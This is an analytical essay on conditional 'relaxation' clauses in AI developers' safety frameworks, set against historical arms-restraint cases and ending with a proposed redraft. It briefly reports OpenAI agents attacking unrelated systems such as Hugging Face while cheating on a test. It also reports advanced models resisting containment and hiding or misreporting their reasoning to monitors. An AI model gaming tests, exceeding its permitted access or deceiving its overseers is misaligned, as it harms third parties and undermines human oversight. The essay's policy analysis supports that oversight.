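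Three months of consultation did restrain the signatories somewhat. In March the Americans had wanted no upper limit on battleship size. On 30 June the three signatories agreed on a limit of 45,000 tons, and Germany signed a similar agreement with Britain the same day. Duff Cooper, the minister responsible for the Royal Navy, told Parliament that this was higher than Britain had wanted but the lowest figure everyone would accept (Hansard, *HC Deb 30 June 1938 vol 337 cc2130-2*, 1938). Britain said it would stay at 40,000 tons for the time being and hoped other European navies would do the same. The United States used the full allowance for its *Iowa* class (Naval Gazing, *The Iowa Class*). Germany was already building the *Bismarck*, which it had declared at 35,000 tons but which came out nearly 7,000 tons heavier.

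The clause did not cause Japan's breach, because Japanese planners had been working on very large battleships since about 1934, hoping to make up in size what they could not match in numbers. The threat of escalation therefore had little chance of deterring them. The clause did let the countries inside the treaty raise the limit by an agreed amount, which may have been better than letting the treaty collapse. But their decision also shows that a strict trigger can be applied loosely under pressure. Officials in Washington knew what the clause required, doubted that anyone had proved it, and went ahead anyway.

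### Nuclear tests

The first pause in nuclear testing survived an early Soviet breach. In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban were due to open, provided the Soviet Union did not test either. The Soviet Union tested on 1 and 3 November. Eisenhower announced on 7 November that this released the United States from its offer, but that it would continue the suspension for the time being. The Soviet Union then stopped too, and the pause lasted almost three years. It would have lasted less than a week if Eisenhower had resumed testing as soon as his condition was broken.

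In August 1959 the Soviet government promised not to resume nuclear testing unless the Western powers did. At the end of that year Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume, though it would give notice first. France, which had never joined the pause, exploded its first bomb in the Sahara on 13 February 1960 and three more by April 1961. Soviet diplomats objected that France's allies, the United States and Britain, could benefit from its tests, and warned that the tests might force the Soviet Union to resume its own. At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing. Within about ten weeks it carried out more than fifty explosions, including the largest in history. The United States resumed in mid-September.

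Whether France had triggered the Soviet condition is debatable. France was a Western power, but it could hardly "resume" tests it had never suspended, and the United States and Britain had kept to the pause. The timing also counts against the official explanation, since the Soviet Union waited eighteen months after the first French test. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bombs, recalls in his *Memoirs* that Khrushchev told a meeting of scientists in July 1961 that tests would resume. When Sakharov objected in a note, Khrushchev answered that politics was not a matter for scientists. The Berlin crisis was nearing its height, and Soviet weapons designers had new bombs to try. Historians generally treat those pressures as more important than anything France did. The French tests still let Moscow present its own decision as a response to the West. A frontier AI developer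 could similarly cite a developer that had joined no agreement as its reason for ending its own restraint.

The later American moratorium, by contrast, held even after another country tested. The United States has not exploded a nuclear device since 23 September 1992, shortly before Congress imposed a nine-month pause. On 3 July 1993 President Clinton extended the pause until at least September 1994, "as long as no other nation tests". If another nation did, he said he would direct the Department of Energy to prepare for tests and ask Congress for approval. China tested on 5 October 1993.

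Clinton ordered the preparations, but no test followed. He extended the moratorium in March 1994 and again in January 1995, although China had tested twice more by then. The United States kept the moratorium when France carried out six tests between September 1995 and January 1996, and it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996. The moratorium continued after India and Pakistan tested in 1998, after the Senate refused to ratify the treaty in 1999, and through six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017.

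Clinton's wording is part of the explanation. He had threatened to prepare for a test and to seek approval, which left several points at which he could stop. An American test would also have damaged his government's efforts to secure a worldwide test ban and, in 1995, to persuade other states to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely. The American weapons laboratories had already conducted more than a thousand tests and had a large new budget for simulations and experiments, so they had less to gain from another explosion than China did. The condition mattered less than the fact that testing would have done the United States more harm than good, whatever China did.

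This restraint has recently come under more strain. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin said that Russia would test if the United States did first. In November of that year Russia withdrew its ratification of the test-ban treaty to match the American position. On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that, because of other countries' testing programmes, he had ordered American tests "on an equal basis". The energy secretary, Chris Wright, said a few days later that these would not involve nuclear explosions. Putin told his officials to draw up proposals on possible preparations for Russian tests, but repeated that Russia would not test first.

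In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms-control official, accused China of secretly carrying out a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020. China denied it. The organisation that monitors the treaty said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded two very small seismic events that day, twelve seconds apart, but they were too weak to identify the cause with confidence. "On an equal basis" is also a condition, and judging whether it has been met depends on evidence as inconclusive as this. The signatories of the naval treaty faced the same uncertainty over the *Yamato* and chose to build.

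### Why some restraints held

The written conditions explain the outcomes poorly. Britain and Germany exchanged conditional promises about gas and about bombing in the same month, but the restraint on gas lasted the whole war and the restraint on bombing lasted less than a year. Jeffrey Legro's *Cooperation under Fire* (1995) tries to account for this difference by comparing three kinds of warfare that many people considered barbarous at the time: gas, the bombing of civilians, and submarine attacks on merchant ships. The comparison is useful because the same governments, in the same war, had said they wanted to limit all three.

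Legro tests three explanations for why countries keep or drop restraints. The first is that a country drops a restraint when it expects to gain from doing so and keeps it when it fears retaliation. The second is that clear, well-established rules hold better than vague ones. The third is what he calls organisational culture, the beliefs within an army, navy or air force about the right way to fight. A service plans, trains and buys equipment according to these beliefs. In war, it tells political leaders what is possible and tends to push for whatever it has prepared for.

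Submarine warfare is the hardest case for the explanation based on rules. In 1936, Germany accepted a rule that a submarine could not sink a merchant ship without first putting the crew and passengers in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted. The rule was specific, had no expiry date and made no exception for a rival's breach. Legal rules on bombing were much vaguer. Yet Germany began loosening its submarine rules within weeks of the war starting in 1939, and by August 1940 its submarines could sink ships without warning in a large area around Britain. German naval officers had long seen attacks on trade as the main purpose of submarines, and they pressed Hitler to lift the restrictions.

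The Royal Navy thought of submarines mostly as weapons against warships. British submarines kept to the rules until the Norway campaign began in the spring of 1940, even though Germany had already broken them and depended on iron ore that came by sea. Legro takes this as evidence against the other two explanations, because a government following reciprocity or its own advantage would have responded sooner.

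The positions were reversed in the air. The Royal Air Force had justified its independence for twenty years by arguing that bombers could win a war by destroying an enemy's industry and morale, while the German air force had prepared mainly to work with the army. So Britain was the first to begin a sustained bombing campaign against the other's homeland, although Germany had more aircraft and could do more damage at the time. Neither army had included gas in its plans, and nobody with much influence in either was asking to use it. German commanders wanted rapid movement, which gas would have hindered, and British officers regarded it as an unwelcome complication.

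In the rule from earlier sections, a military service's culture affects both the felt duty v and the loss c from holding back. An air force that has spent two decades preparing to bomb cities gives up a great deal by not bombing them. If AI companies are similar, a developer's response to a careless rival may depend more on what its staff have built and practised than on its published clause. A company whose teams had prepared for a delay by warning customers and readying alternatives would lose less by holding back than one that had organised everything around a launch date.

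There are reasons to be cautious about Legro's account. It covers only two countries and three weapons in one war, which is little evidence for choosing between three explanations. Political leaders also sometimes overruled their services. Culture is hard to measure independently of conduct, because the officers who wrote the plans later recommended what to do. The norm against gas may also have helped shape that culture by making the armies less interested in gas.

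Richard Price makes the case for that norm in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997). He doubts that cruelty or limited usefulness is enough to explain why gas is treated differently from other weapons. In 1899 governments at The Hague banned shells whose purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas, before any army had such a weapon in service. They gave up little, and the ban did not prevent the gas attacks of the First World War. But it established gas as a separate category of weapon, and later treaties built on that.

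The special status of gas was still far from obvious in 1920. Zanders reports that military advisers to the League of Nations concluded that gas was a cruel way to fight soldiers, but no crueler than some other methods. Two years later, five powers signed a treaty at Washington that banned gas, but it failed because France objected to its provisions on submarines. Price argues that the norm developed through accidents like these, and through politics, until any use of gas counted as an outrage in itself.

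He also thinks fear of retaliation doesn't fully explain the restraint on using gas in the Second World War. Both sides feared having their cities bombed and both could retaliate, but the bombing went ahead. Leaders also had to see the first use of gas as a line whose crossing would change the war. On this view, the reservations to the Geneva Protocol may have helped, because a government that reserves the right to respond to an act has publicly classed that act as an offence. OpenAI's clause treats a careless release similarly.

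Price and Legro agree that the threat of retaliation does not fully explain why states refrained from using gas. Price also credits shared disapproval, while Legro credits the habits of military organisations, and the evidence on gas fits both accounts. Bombing and submarine warfare fit Legro's account better, because widespread disapproval of both before the war did not prevent them.

### The cases side by side

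| Restraint | Did the trigger occur? | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Gas between Britain and Germany, 1939–45 | Arguably, through Japan | Both held back |
| Bombing of towns, 1939–40 | Yes, in Poland at once | Britain and France waited eight months |
| Battleship limits, 1936–38 | Yes, but without proof | The signatories raised the limit together |
| US test suspension, 1958 | Yes, within days | The United States held back |
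| Soviet test suspension, 1959–61 | Disputed (French tests) | The Soviet Union resumed after eighteen months |
| US test moratorium, from 1993 | Yes, within three months | The United States prepared but did not test |

No government in the table relaxed its restraint as soon as it had grounds to do so. These cases therefore give little support to critics who expect every lapse to cause a general collapse when restraint is conditional, or to defenders who rely on deterrence. In the earlier example, the threat would deter a rival only if the rival thought a response was at least 83% likely, and a rival that had studied these cases would think it much less likely than that.

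Six cases are too few to settle much, and they are not fully independent, since two involve the same countries in the same war and three belong to one long argument about nuclear tests. Relying on famous cases also favours episodes in which something dramatic happened over conditional promises that governments quietly kept because nobody tested them. States may attach conditions mainly when they already distrust each other, in which case restraint would be fragile however they phrased it. The best comparison would be a similar restraint at the same time with no stated condition, but only the submarine rules come close, and they failed early.

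States and AI developers also differ in whom their retaliation harms. A country that answers a gas attack with gas injures the country that broke the rule, whereas a developer that relaxes its safeguards in response to a rival mostly endangers the public. Governments can also inspect rival companies and impose the same rule on each, which neither Roosevelt nor the signatories of the naval treaty could do to Japan.

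## What has followed the clauses at AI companies

No developer appears to have publicly invoked a relaxation clause by early December 2026. OpenAI's April 2025 clause requires it to acknowledge any adjustment, so if it has followed its policy, it has never used the clause. Anthropic replaced its similar exception in February 2026 and had never announced using it.

### Where else such terms appear

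OpenAI was not the first large developer to write terms of this kind.

| Date | Developer | Terms about other developers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | It might lower its safeguards if another developer reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Its adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
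| February 2025 | Meta | A model reaches the highest risk level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | It could adjust its safeguards after confirming a rival's lapse |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Joining clauses replace the earlier exception |

The dates are equally consistent with OpenAI copying Anthropic or Google DeepMind and with the companies drafting their clauses in parallel. METR published its suggested escape clause in 2023, and everyone who later wrote a framework could have read it. Several frameworks came out in February 2025 because companies had promised at a summit in Seoul to publish them before the next summit, in Paris. The wording also varies more than one would expect from copying. Google DeepMind reasons that some precautions do society little good unless all developers take them, and unlike OpenAI, it sets no procedure for confirming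 or announcing a rival's lapse.

Meta's wording can have the same effect as a relaxation clause, though it isn't one. If a competitor released an unprotected model that could help someone cause a catastrophe, a similar model from Meta would no longer *uniquely* enable that catastrophe. Meta could then assign its own model a lower risk level without invoking a clause. Google DeepMind could also let a rival's conduct influence it without telling anyone, so the lack of public invocations is weaker evidence about these two companies than about OpenAI.

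### A possible trigger

Elon Musk's company xAI may have come close to triggering OpenAI's clause on 9 July 2025, when it released Grok 4, one of the most capable models of the time, without publishing any account of its safety tests. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release "reckless". Eight days after the release, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, the first system it treated as High in biology and chemistry, with the safeguards its framework required.

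OpenAI would have struggled to prove a lapse by xAI, because outsiders didn't know whether Grok 4 had reached the High threshold, and in August xAI described filters it used against biological and chemical requests. Still, three months after the clause appeared, the two researchers condemned a rival's apparent carelessness, so the clause had evidently not led them to see such conduct as normal.

This evidence does not show that the clauses deterred anyone. A developer can amend a framework it wrote itself, which is easier than proving that a rival has lapsed. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025 to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, about a week before it first applied ASL-3 protections to a model. Its February 2026 rewrite of the framework went much further. Karnofsky leaned against keeping the old policy until Anthropic had to invoke its exception, but said that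 doing so would not obviously have been wrong.

### Reactions to Anthropic's rewrite

Many of the sharpest reactions came from people who had taken the old policy as a promise to pause. Oliver Habryka said that employees had told him the policy would bind them, and that none of them had described it as depending on other companies adopting something similar. He argued that Anthropic could have written that condition down if it had intended it. Another critic thought a company hadn't committed to pausing if it could change the commitment whenever its leaders no longer wanted to pause.

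Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who had called the conditions for a pause "very clear" in 2023, answered critics that the conditions had been clear in the text and that he had never said the text couldn't change. He also conceded that his case for such policies had always relied on governments turning them into law, which he now thought extremely unlikely.

Some critics said people had chosen careers because of the old promise. Karnofsky guessed this was partly true but was surprised by how few specific examples he had seen of who promised what and who made important plans because of it. Drake Thomas's remark that the promises played "some role" in recruitment is consistent with both positions. Nobody seems to have counted the people affected, and those who felt misled had little reason to give a company executive the details.

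Karnofsky also answered the charge that Anthropic was signalling it would defect first. He said the rewrite doesn't announce that the company will proceed whatever the risk, and that he wouldn't want it to proceed with a high-risk model if an industry-wide pause looked possible. If it did proceed, it would have to publish what it knew about competitors' safeguards and what it had done to encourage regulation. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, so he isn't neutral, and one commenter complained that people were ignoring the financial interests of those defending the change.

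Other readers worried about the effect on the industry. One compared Anthropic's recommendations for other companies to a meat-eater's advice to go vegan. Another pointed out that if no company had to show its risks were low before releasing a model, releasing without such proof would become standard practice.

Karnofsky reports a fair amount of discussion inside Anthropic about whether its new roadmap of safety goals would motivate people as strongly as the old commitments had, now that missing a goal no longer meant a delay. He was fairly optimistic but called it an open question.

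### Delays without the old promise

The first substantial evidence on that question came nine months later, on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic said it would delay the main training of its next generation of models from November to January to better protect the models' weights and improve their alignment (how reliably they act as intended). Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that no particular incident caused the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory. The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It is moving more than 100 technical staff, including several of its most senior people in model development, to safety and security work.

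Anthropic did this while a rival continued to advance. According to Constantin, Google DeepMind had credited AI's help in improving itself for a leap in the performance of its Gemini models a day before the announcement. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, but it later accepted, on its own, a delay that risked its position in that race. This is evidence against the prediction that the rewrite would destroy its willingness to hold back.

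Critics can reply that the old promise might have required much more. It was generally understood to require protection against state-backed hackers once AI could automate research. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that within two years without pausing, potentially for years, or doing something with a similar effect. In November Anthropic told investors that it had met its current threshold for automated research. A six-week delay is about an eighth as long as a one-year pause. But that comparison only matters if Anthropic would have kept the old promise, and Karnofsky defended the rewrite by arguing that keeping the promise would have been unwise.

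### Anthropic's call for pacing and the replies

Anthropic had begun to change course in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on the 12th, Amodei (2026) said AI companies had to slow the rate at which they improved their models. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents, while trying to cheat on a test, had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

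His plan had three steps, which he said did not have to happen strictly in order. In the first, each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, whatever its rivals did. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law made coordination difficult. The third was coordination with authoritarian governments. Most of the actual slowing down therefore depended on others.

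Within a day, Elon Musk of xAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said they agreed with Amodei, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Altman also promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access".

Anthropic began giving such access to a team from METR on 15 October, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The two programmes differ more than the pledges did.

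| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Described as employee-like | Separate, agreed scopes for each organisation |
| Length | Ongoing, under the September pledge | Four months for Apollo Research, six weeks for Transluce |
| Redactions | Any non-public information, but METR may say when this affects its findings | Confidential information, but Apollo may explain how this affects its conclusions |

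Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the lengths of the OpenAI pilots. METR will also examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. Goodfire, the fourth organisation, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers study what happens inside their models.

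In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers said this fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI told NPR that it expected to deepen these arrangements and that no standards for them existed yet. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme did not meet the pledge.

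The sequence resembles two of the experimental results. In the survey by Aklin and colleagues, only an unconditional foreign promise made people more ambitious, and Anthropic's unconditional step came a few hours before OpenAI's similar pledge. In Fischbacher and Gächter's game, most conditional cooperators gave somewhat less than they expected others to give, and OpenAI's programme offered somewhat less than Anthropic's. Both resemblances could be accidental, because Anthropic's example was only one of several pressures on OpenAI that autumn.

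### Other reasons for OpenAI to follow

Altman might have promised outside scrutiny that month even without Amodei's essay. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, so the company already needed to reassure people. The week before the essay, the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Hubinger had echoed the warning. The Council on Foreign Relations also mentions reports that people had tried to use Anthropic's models for work that could help build biological weapons.

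It is harder to tell what role government pressure played. On 29 September six AI companies signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presented its November programme as fulfilling the Accord and, as Mowshowitz notes, didn't mention Altman's earlier pledge. Anthropic cited both the Accord and its own commitment when it gave METR access.

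The Accord was signed seventeen days after Altman's pledge, so the signing can't have prompted the pledge, though companies may have known that the White House was planning something. The Accord could have prompted OpenAI to follow through. It could also have made a weaker programme acceptable by giving OpenAI an easier standard to meet. Either way, the pressure was mild. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president, at the signing, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

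The Council on Foreign Relations points out that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars. AI stocks fell after the calls for restraint, which gave the companies a reason to do less than they had said. But a company about to go public might also want outside evaluators to vouch for it to reassure investors, especially after an incident like the attack on Hugging Face.

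According to Amodei, recruits help Anthropic's "race to the top" influence other companies. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a safety norm can spread through the job market without any executive expecting rivals to be careful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds this appealing but suspects that some candidates name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about. He also objects that Anthropic draws others into a race to build more powerful AI at the same time. Amodei is an interested party relying on recollection, and he gives no figures for how often rivals changed their behaviour.

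Conditional and unconditional announcements are also hard to compare in this episode, because letting in evaluators demands far less of a developer than slowing down does, and less demanding steps are easier both to take alone and to copy. Under the rule from earlier sections, a developer with a low c can act even if it expects little of its rivals. OpenAI may have followed because the step demanded little, in which case an unconditional pledge to stop training might have had no imitators.

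### Pausing only with China

On 6 December 2026, Amodei wrote that the American industry should pause AI development only as part of a global move that included China, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He called the chance of China joining "very low", but added, "we should try". He thought a pause could give researchers at least an extra year or two to work on safety.

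This joining clause covers a whole country, and its author doesn't expect its trigger to be met. He thought a global slowdown was more realistic, with democracies constraining China through security measures and export controls, and China limiting its own development because AI threatened the Communist Party's hold on power. Chinese readers might reasonably take the statement more as a description of how the United States could hold China back than as an invitation.

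It came only six days after Anthropic announced its own delay, but the two positions are compatible. A six-week postponement leaves a company in the race, while an open-ended national pause might not. In his November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing both infeasible and undesirable, yet he wrote that if Anthropic came to believe AI couldn't be built safely, "we would stop". That sentence sets no condition about rivals or China. The company evidently makes some promises that depend on what rivals do and some that don't, and its staff may give more weight to whichever kind its leaders act on.

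### What staff seem to believe

The available evidence suggests that announced conditions have not worn away the professional norm against unsafe work. If they had, employees should gradually stop raising objections to such work that have nothing to do with rivals. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed that the most powerful unreleased models could be safely released. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

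Their reasons concerned the models themselves. The sources said that in internal tests the most advanced models had been difficult or impossible to contain, and that some had hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them. By then, OpenAI's clause had been public for nineteen months and Anthropic's rewrite for nine.

The report also suggests that a norm among staff may not control what a company does. Researchers told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several employees thought their leaders had lost touch with how serious the risks were. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us" and pointed to its delayed training.

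Two dozen sources can't establish what thousands of employees think. Worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter, and nobody has comparable interviews from before the clauses. The models had also become much more dangerous in the meantime. Staff could have grown more tolerant of any given level of risk and still have objected more often, because the risk had risen faster than their tolerance. Still, Mills's sources make it hard to argue that the clauses had eliminated the norm by late 2026.

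### Isolating the effect of the clauses

Competition, weak regulation and faster progress could together have produced nearly everything described here. Competition explains why developers want room to relax their commitments, and the lack of binding rules explains why they could rewrite them. Faster progress raised the commercial cost of waiting, but also made it more dangerous to go ahead. All three factors changed while companies were publishing their clauses, so a simple comparison of conduct before and after April 2025 or February 2026 would show little about the effect of the clauses themselves.

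A better study would compare developers that adopted clauses with developers that didn't, over the same months. Suppose four have them and eight don't, and independent testers score everyone's safeguards out of 100. If the average falls from 80 to 72 in the first group and from 70 to 66 in the second, the clauses might account for the extra 4-point drop. But one developer in the first group could produce that gap alone if its score fell by an additional 16 points for an unrelated reason, such as a change of leadership. With so few frontier developers, a study of scores would also need other evidence.

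Researchers could repeatedly survey staff and executives anonymously, asking how likely each rival is to keep its safeguards and whether they would approve a risky release if every rival were careful. If respondents became less confident in rivals' safeguards after a new clause, that would support the argument about expectations. If more of them said they would approve the release, that would support the argument about duty. Records of internal release decisions would be even more useful. If reviewers began citing competitors' conduct soon after a clause appeared, and mainly in the areas it covered, competition in general would be a less convincing explanation.

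Companies already withhold much of this kind of information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. An evaluator who heard a manager justify a launch by pointing to a careless rival might therefore be unable to report it.

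## Whether wording or the order of moves can avoid the harm

Lawyers have long disagreed about whether an exception belongs in the text of a rule. People may take a rule more seriously if it has no exceptions. A developer worried about the effects of publishing a condition could therefore promise restraint unconditionally and deal with an emergency if one arose.

### Exceptions outside the text

Meir Dan-Cohen's *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules* (1984) describes two audiences for criminal law. Conduct rules tell the public how to behave, and decision rules tell judges and other officials how to treat people who have misbehaved. Dan-Cohen imagines a country where each group hears only the rules meant for it. The public would hear that threats never excuse a crime, so people would resist threats as hard as they could, but judges would still excuse a defendant who couldn't reasonably have resisted.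 In a real country the defence of duress is public, and people who know about it may give in sooner. Dan-Cohen thinks real legal systems still partly separate the two audiences, in part through technical language that most people don't understand.

A developer could try the same thing by telling its engineers never to release a model without certain safeguards, while its board privately kept the option to make an exception. Anthropic's footnoted exception had a similar effect before 2026, and some readers later felt misled. Dan-Cohen's judges also had no part in the crimes they excused, whereas a company's leaders would be excusing their own decision.

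Oren Gross's *Chaos and Rules* (2003) argues for leaving exceptions out of a rule, and the argument doesn't depend on hiding anything. Gross writes about how democracies respond to violent crises, and fears that emergency powers approved in advance will spread into ordinary government. He would keep the rule absolute and accept that an official may sometimes break it to prevent a catastrophe. The official must then admit what she did, and the public decides whether to forgive or punish her. Because she can't be sure of forgiveness, she has a strong reason to break the rule only when the danger is real.

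Governments usually write exceptions into trade agreements, and Rosendorff and Milner explain why in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001). A government that promises low tariffs doesn't know how hard its own industries will press for protection in five years. If the agreement allows no exceptions, the government may refuse to sign, or sign and later abandon the whole agreement. An escape clause lets it raise a tariff for a while and then return to the agreed rate. Rosendorff and Milner argue that using the clause must carry a penalty, because governments would otherwise use it constantly.

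Suppose a government gains 2 at home from a protective tariff in an ordinary year and 8 in a crisis, and would lose 7 if the agreement collapsed. Without an escape clause, it keeps its promise in ordinary years but imposes the tariff in a crisis, and the agreement collapses. With an escape clause that carries a penalty of 5, it uses the clause only in a crisis, and the agreement survives. If the penalty were only 1, it would use the clause every year. If the penalty were more than 7, it would let the agreement collapse in a crisis rather than use the clause.

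It also helps if somebody else can judge whether a government qualifies for the exception. In 2002 President George W. Bush used such a clause to impose tariffs of up to 30% on imported steel. The World Trade Organization ruled that the United States had not met the conditions, and the European Union prepared to retaliate. Bush lifted the tariffs in December 2003.

### When the company can rewrite the rule

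All three arguments assume that whoever wants the exception can't change the rule, but AI developers usually can. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect, and it has issued nine versions since 2023. OpenAI calls its framework "a living document".

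Gross's approach has a serious problem, because an official who breaks the law has to face the public, whereas a company can amend an inconvenient absolute promise instead of breaking it. The law may even encourage such amendments. Under California's SB 53, the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating the safety framework that the law makes it publish. The developer can avoid the fine by changing the framework first, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic deals with SB 53 in separate documents, so breaking a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy wouldn't necessarily be illegal.

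Rosendorff and Milner's reasoning fits somewhat better. Some developers might never have adopted a framework without an escape clause, just as some governments wouldn't sign a trade agreement without one. But a developer that can amend its escape clause can avoid the penalty for using it. And when a government raises a tariff, its trading partners can demand compensation or retaliate, while the public has no comparable remedy when a developer relaxes its safeguards.

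For most developers today, a written exception is probably better than an absolute promise, which is worth little if the developer can delete it overnight. That would change if loosening a policy took time, for example if any weakening took effect only 90 days after it was published. A company that faced an emergency before then would have to break its word in public, as Gross wants, so an absolute promise would be worth considerably more.

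### Choosing the words

With a floor, part of the developer's duty no longer depends on what its rivals do. In the earlier example, one careless developer could draw four others down from level 10 to level 3, but with a floor of 8 they would drop only to 8.

Deciding where to set the floor is harder. Anthropic's floor is roughly the set of protections it already had, which may be too weak for more dangerous models. A developer could instead define the floor by a result. For example, the standard could be that a team of experts with a week's access to the model can't get usable instructions for making a known pathogen. Filters would have to improve along with the models to keep meeting that standard.

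The next choice is who judges whether a rival has lapsed, since a developer that wants to launch has a motive to find its rivals careless. At OpenAI, a group of its own safety leaders reviews whether safeguards are adequate and makes recommendations, and senior management decides. Anthropic says it will use its "best judgment" when it can't tell whether one of its scenarios applies. Outside reviewers of its risk reports may publish their disagreements with its reasoning but can't overrule it.

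An outside judge would need inside access to both companies. METR now has some access to Anthropic and OpenAI. If the two companies agreed, METR could in principle tell each whether the other's safeguards were comparable without revealing how those safeguards worked.

Requiring two impartial reviewers to agree on the same rival would prevent many mistakes. If their errors are independent, the 19% chance of a wrongful finding in the earlier example falls to about 1%. However, if each would recognise a real lapse 80% of the time, both would do so only 64% of the time, so a careless rival would have less to fear.

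Some triggers, including Anthropic's, depend on a developer's opinion of its own models. *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its filing for a stock-market listing that it might "imminently" meet its policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress. Because companies can face legal penalties for misleading investors, a trigger tied to what a company tells investors might be harder for the company to interpret in its own favor than one tied to a definition it can revise.

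OpenAI's clause sets no waiting period, so the company could announce a relaxation and carry it out on the same day. Advance notice would give the rival time to fix the lapse or prove that it never happened. Other developers would also be less likely to mistake the change for an unprovoked defection, and OpenAI's staff could object before the change took effect.

A rival would take OpenAI's threat to relax safeguards more seriously if it said "will" instead of "may", but if the threat failed, OpenAI would have to either weaken its safeguards or break its word. Clinton avoided this dilemma by promising only to prepare for nuclear tests. A developer could use both words, saying that it *will* publicise a rival's lapse, report it to regulators and press for a rule that binds everyone, and that it *may* relax a safeguard. The promised steps would put pressure on the rival without endangering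 the public.

In Anthropic's "general upleveling" scenario, the company tries to match a competitor's improvement, whereas matching usually means lowering safeguards to a rival's level. Errors do less damage when the matching is upward. If a developer underrates a rival's safeguards, it only misses a chance to improve, while the same error under a relaxation clause may lead it to lower its own safeguards.

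A promise by rivals to match safety improvements can also reduce what a developer loses by going first. Suppose a developer with a strict filter loses 5 customers a year while no rival has one, and 1 a year once they all do. Over three years it loses 15 customers if nobody copies the filter, but only 7 if rivals copy it after the first year. Anthropic's version of this promise gives rivals limited reassurance, because Anthropic judges for itself whether copying the safeguard would cost too much. Amodei's "race to the top" relies on a similar process, with no written promise from rivals. He acknowledges that it works better for the leading company, and that being ahead also accelerates the field.

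### One clause rewritten

A version of OpenAI's clause that used these choices might read as follows.

> Whatever other developers do, we will keep safeguards strong enough to meet the tests in Annex 1. We may relax a safeguard that exceeds this minimum only if two independent assessors find that another frontier developer has released a High-capability model in the same area without comparable protection. We will publish their finding at once, report it to regulators and press for a rule that binds every developer, including us. We will name the safeguard at least 60 days before relaxing it, and will keep it if the other developer corrects the lapse in that time. Any relaxation will end after six months unless the assessors renew their finding. We will match any significantly better safeguard that we could adopt at similar cost. No amendment that weakens this section will take effect until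 60 days after we publish it.

Suppose a rival releases a model on 1 March that will coach novices through making a known pathogen. Under its existing clause, OpenAI could confirm this itself, announce that it was removing most of its own filters against such requests, and remove them the same day, if it judged that the clause's other conditions were met.

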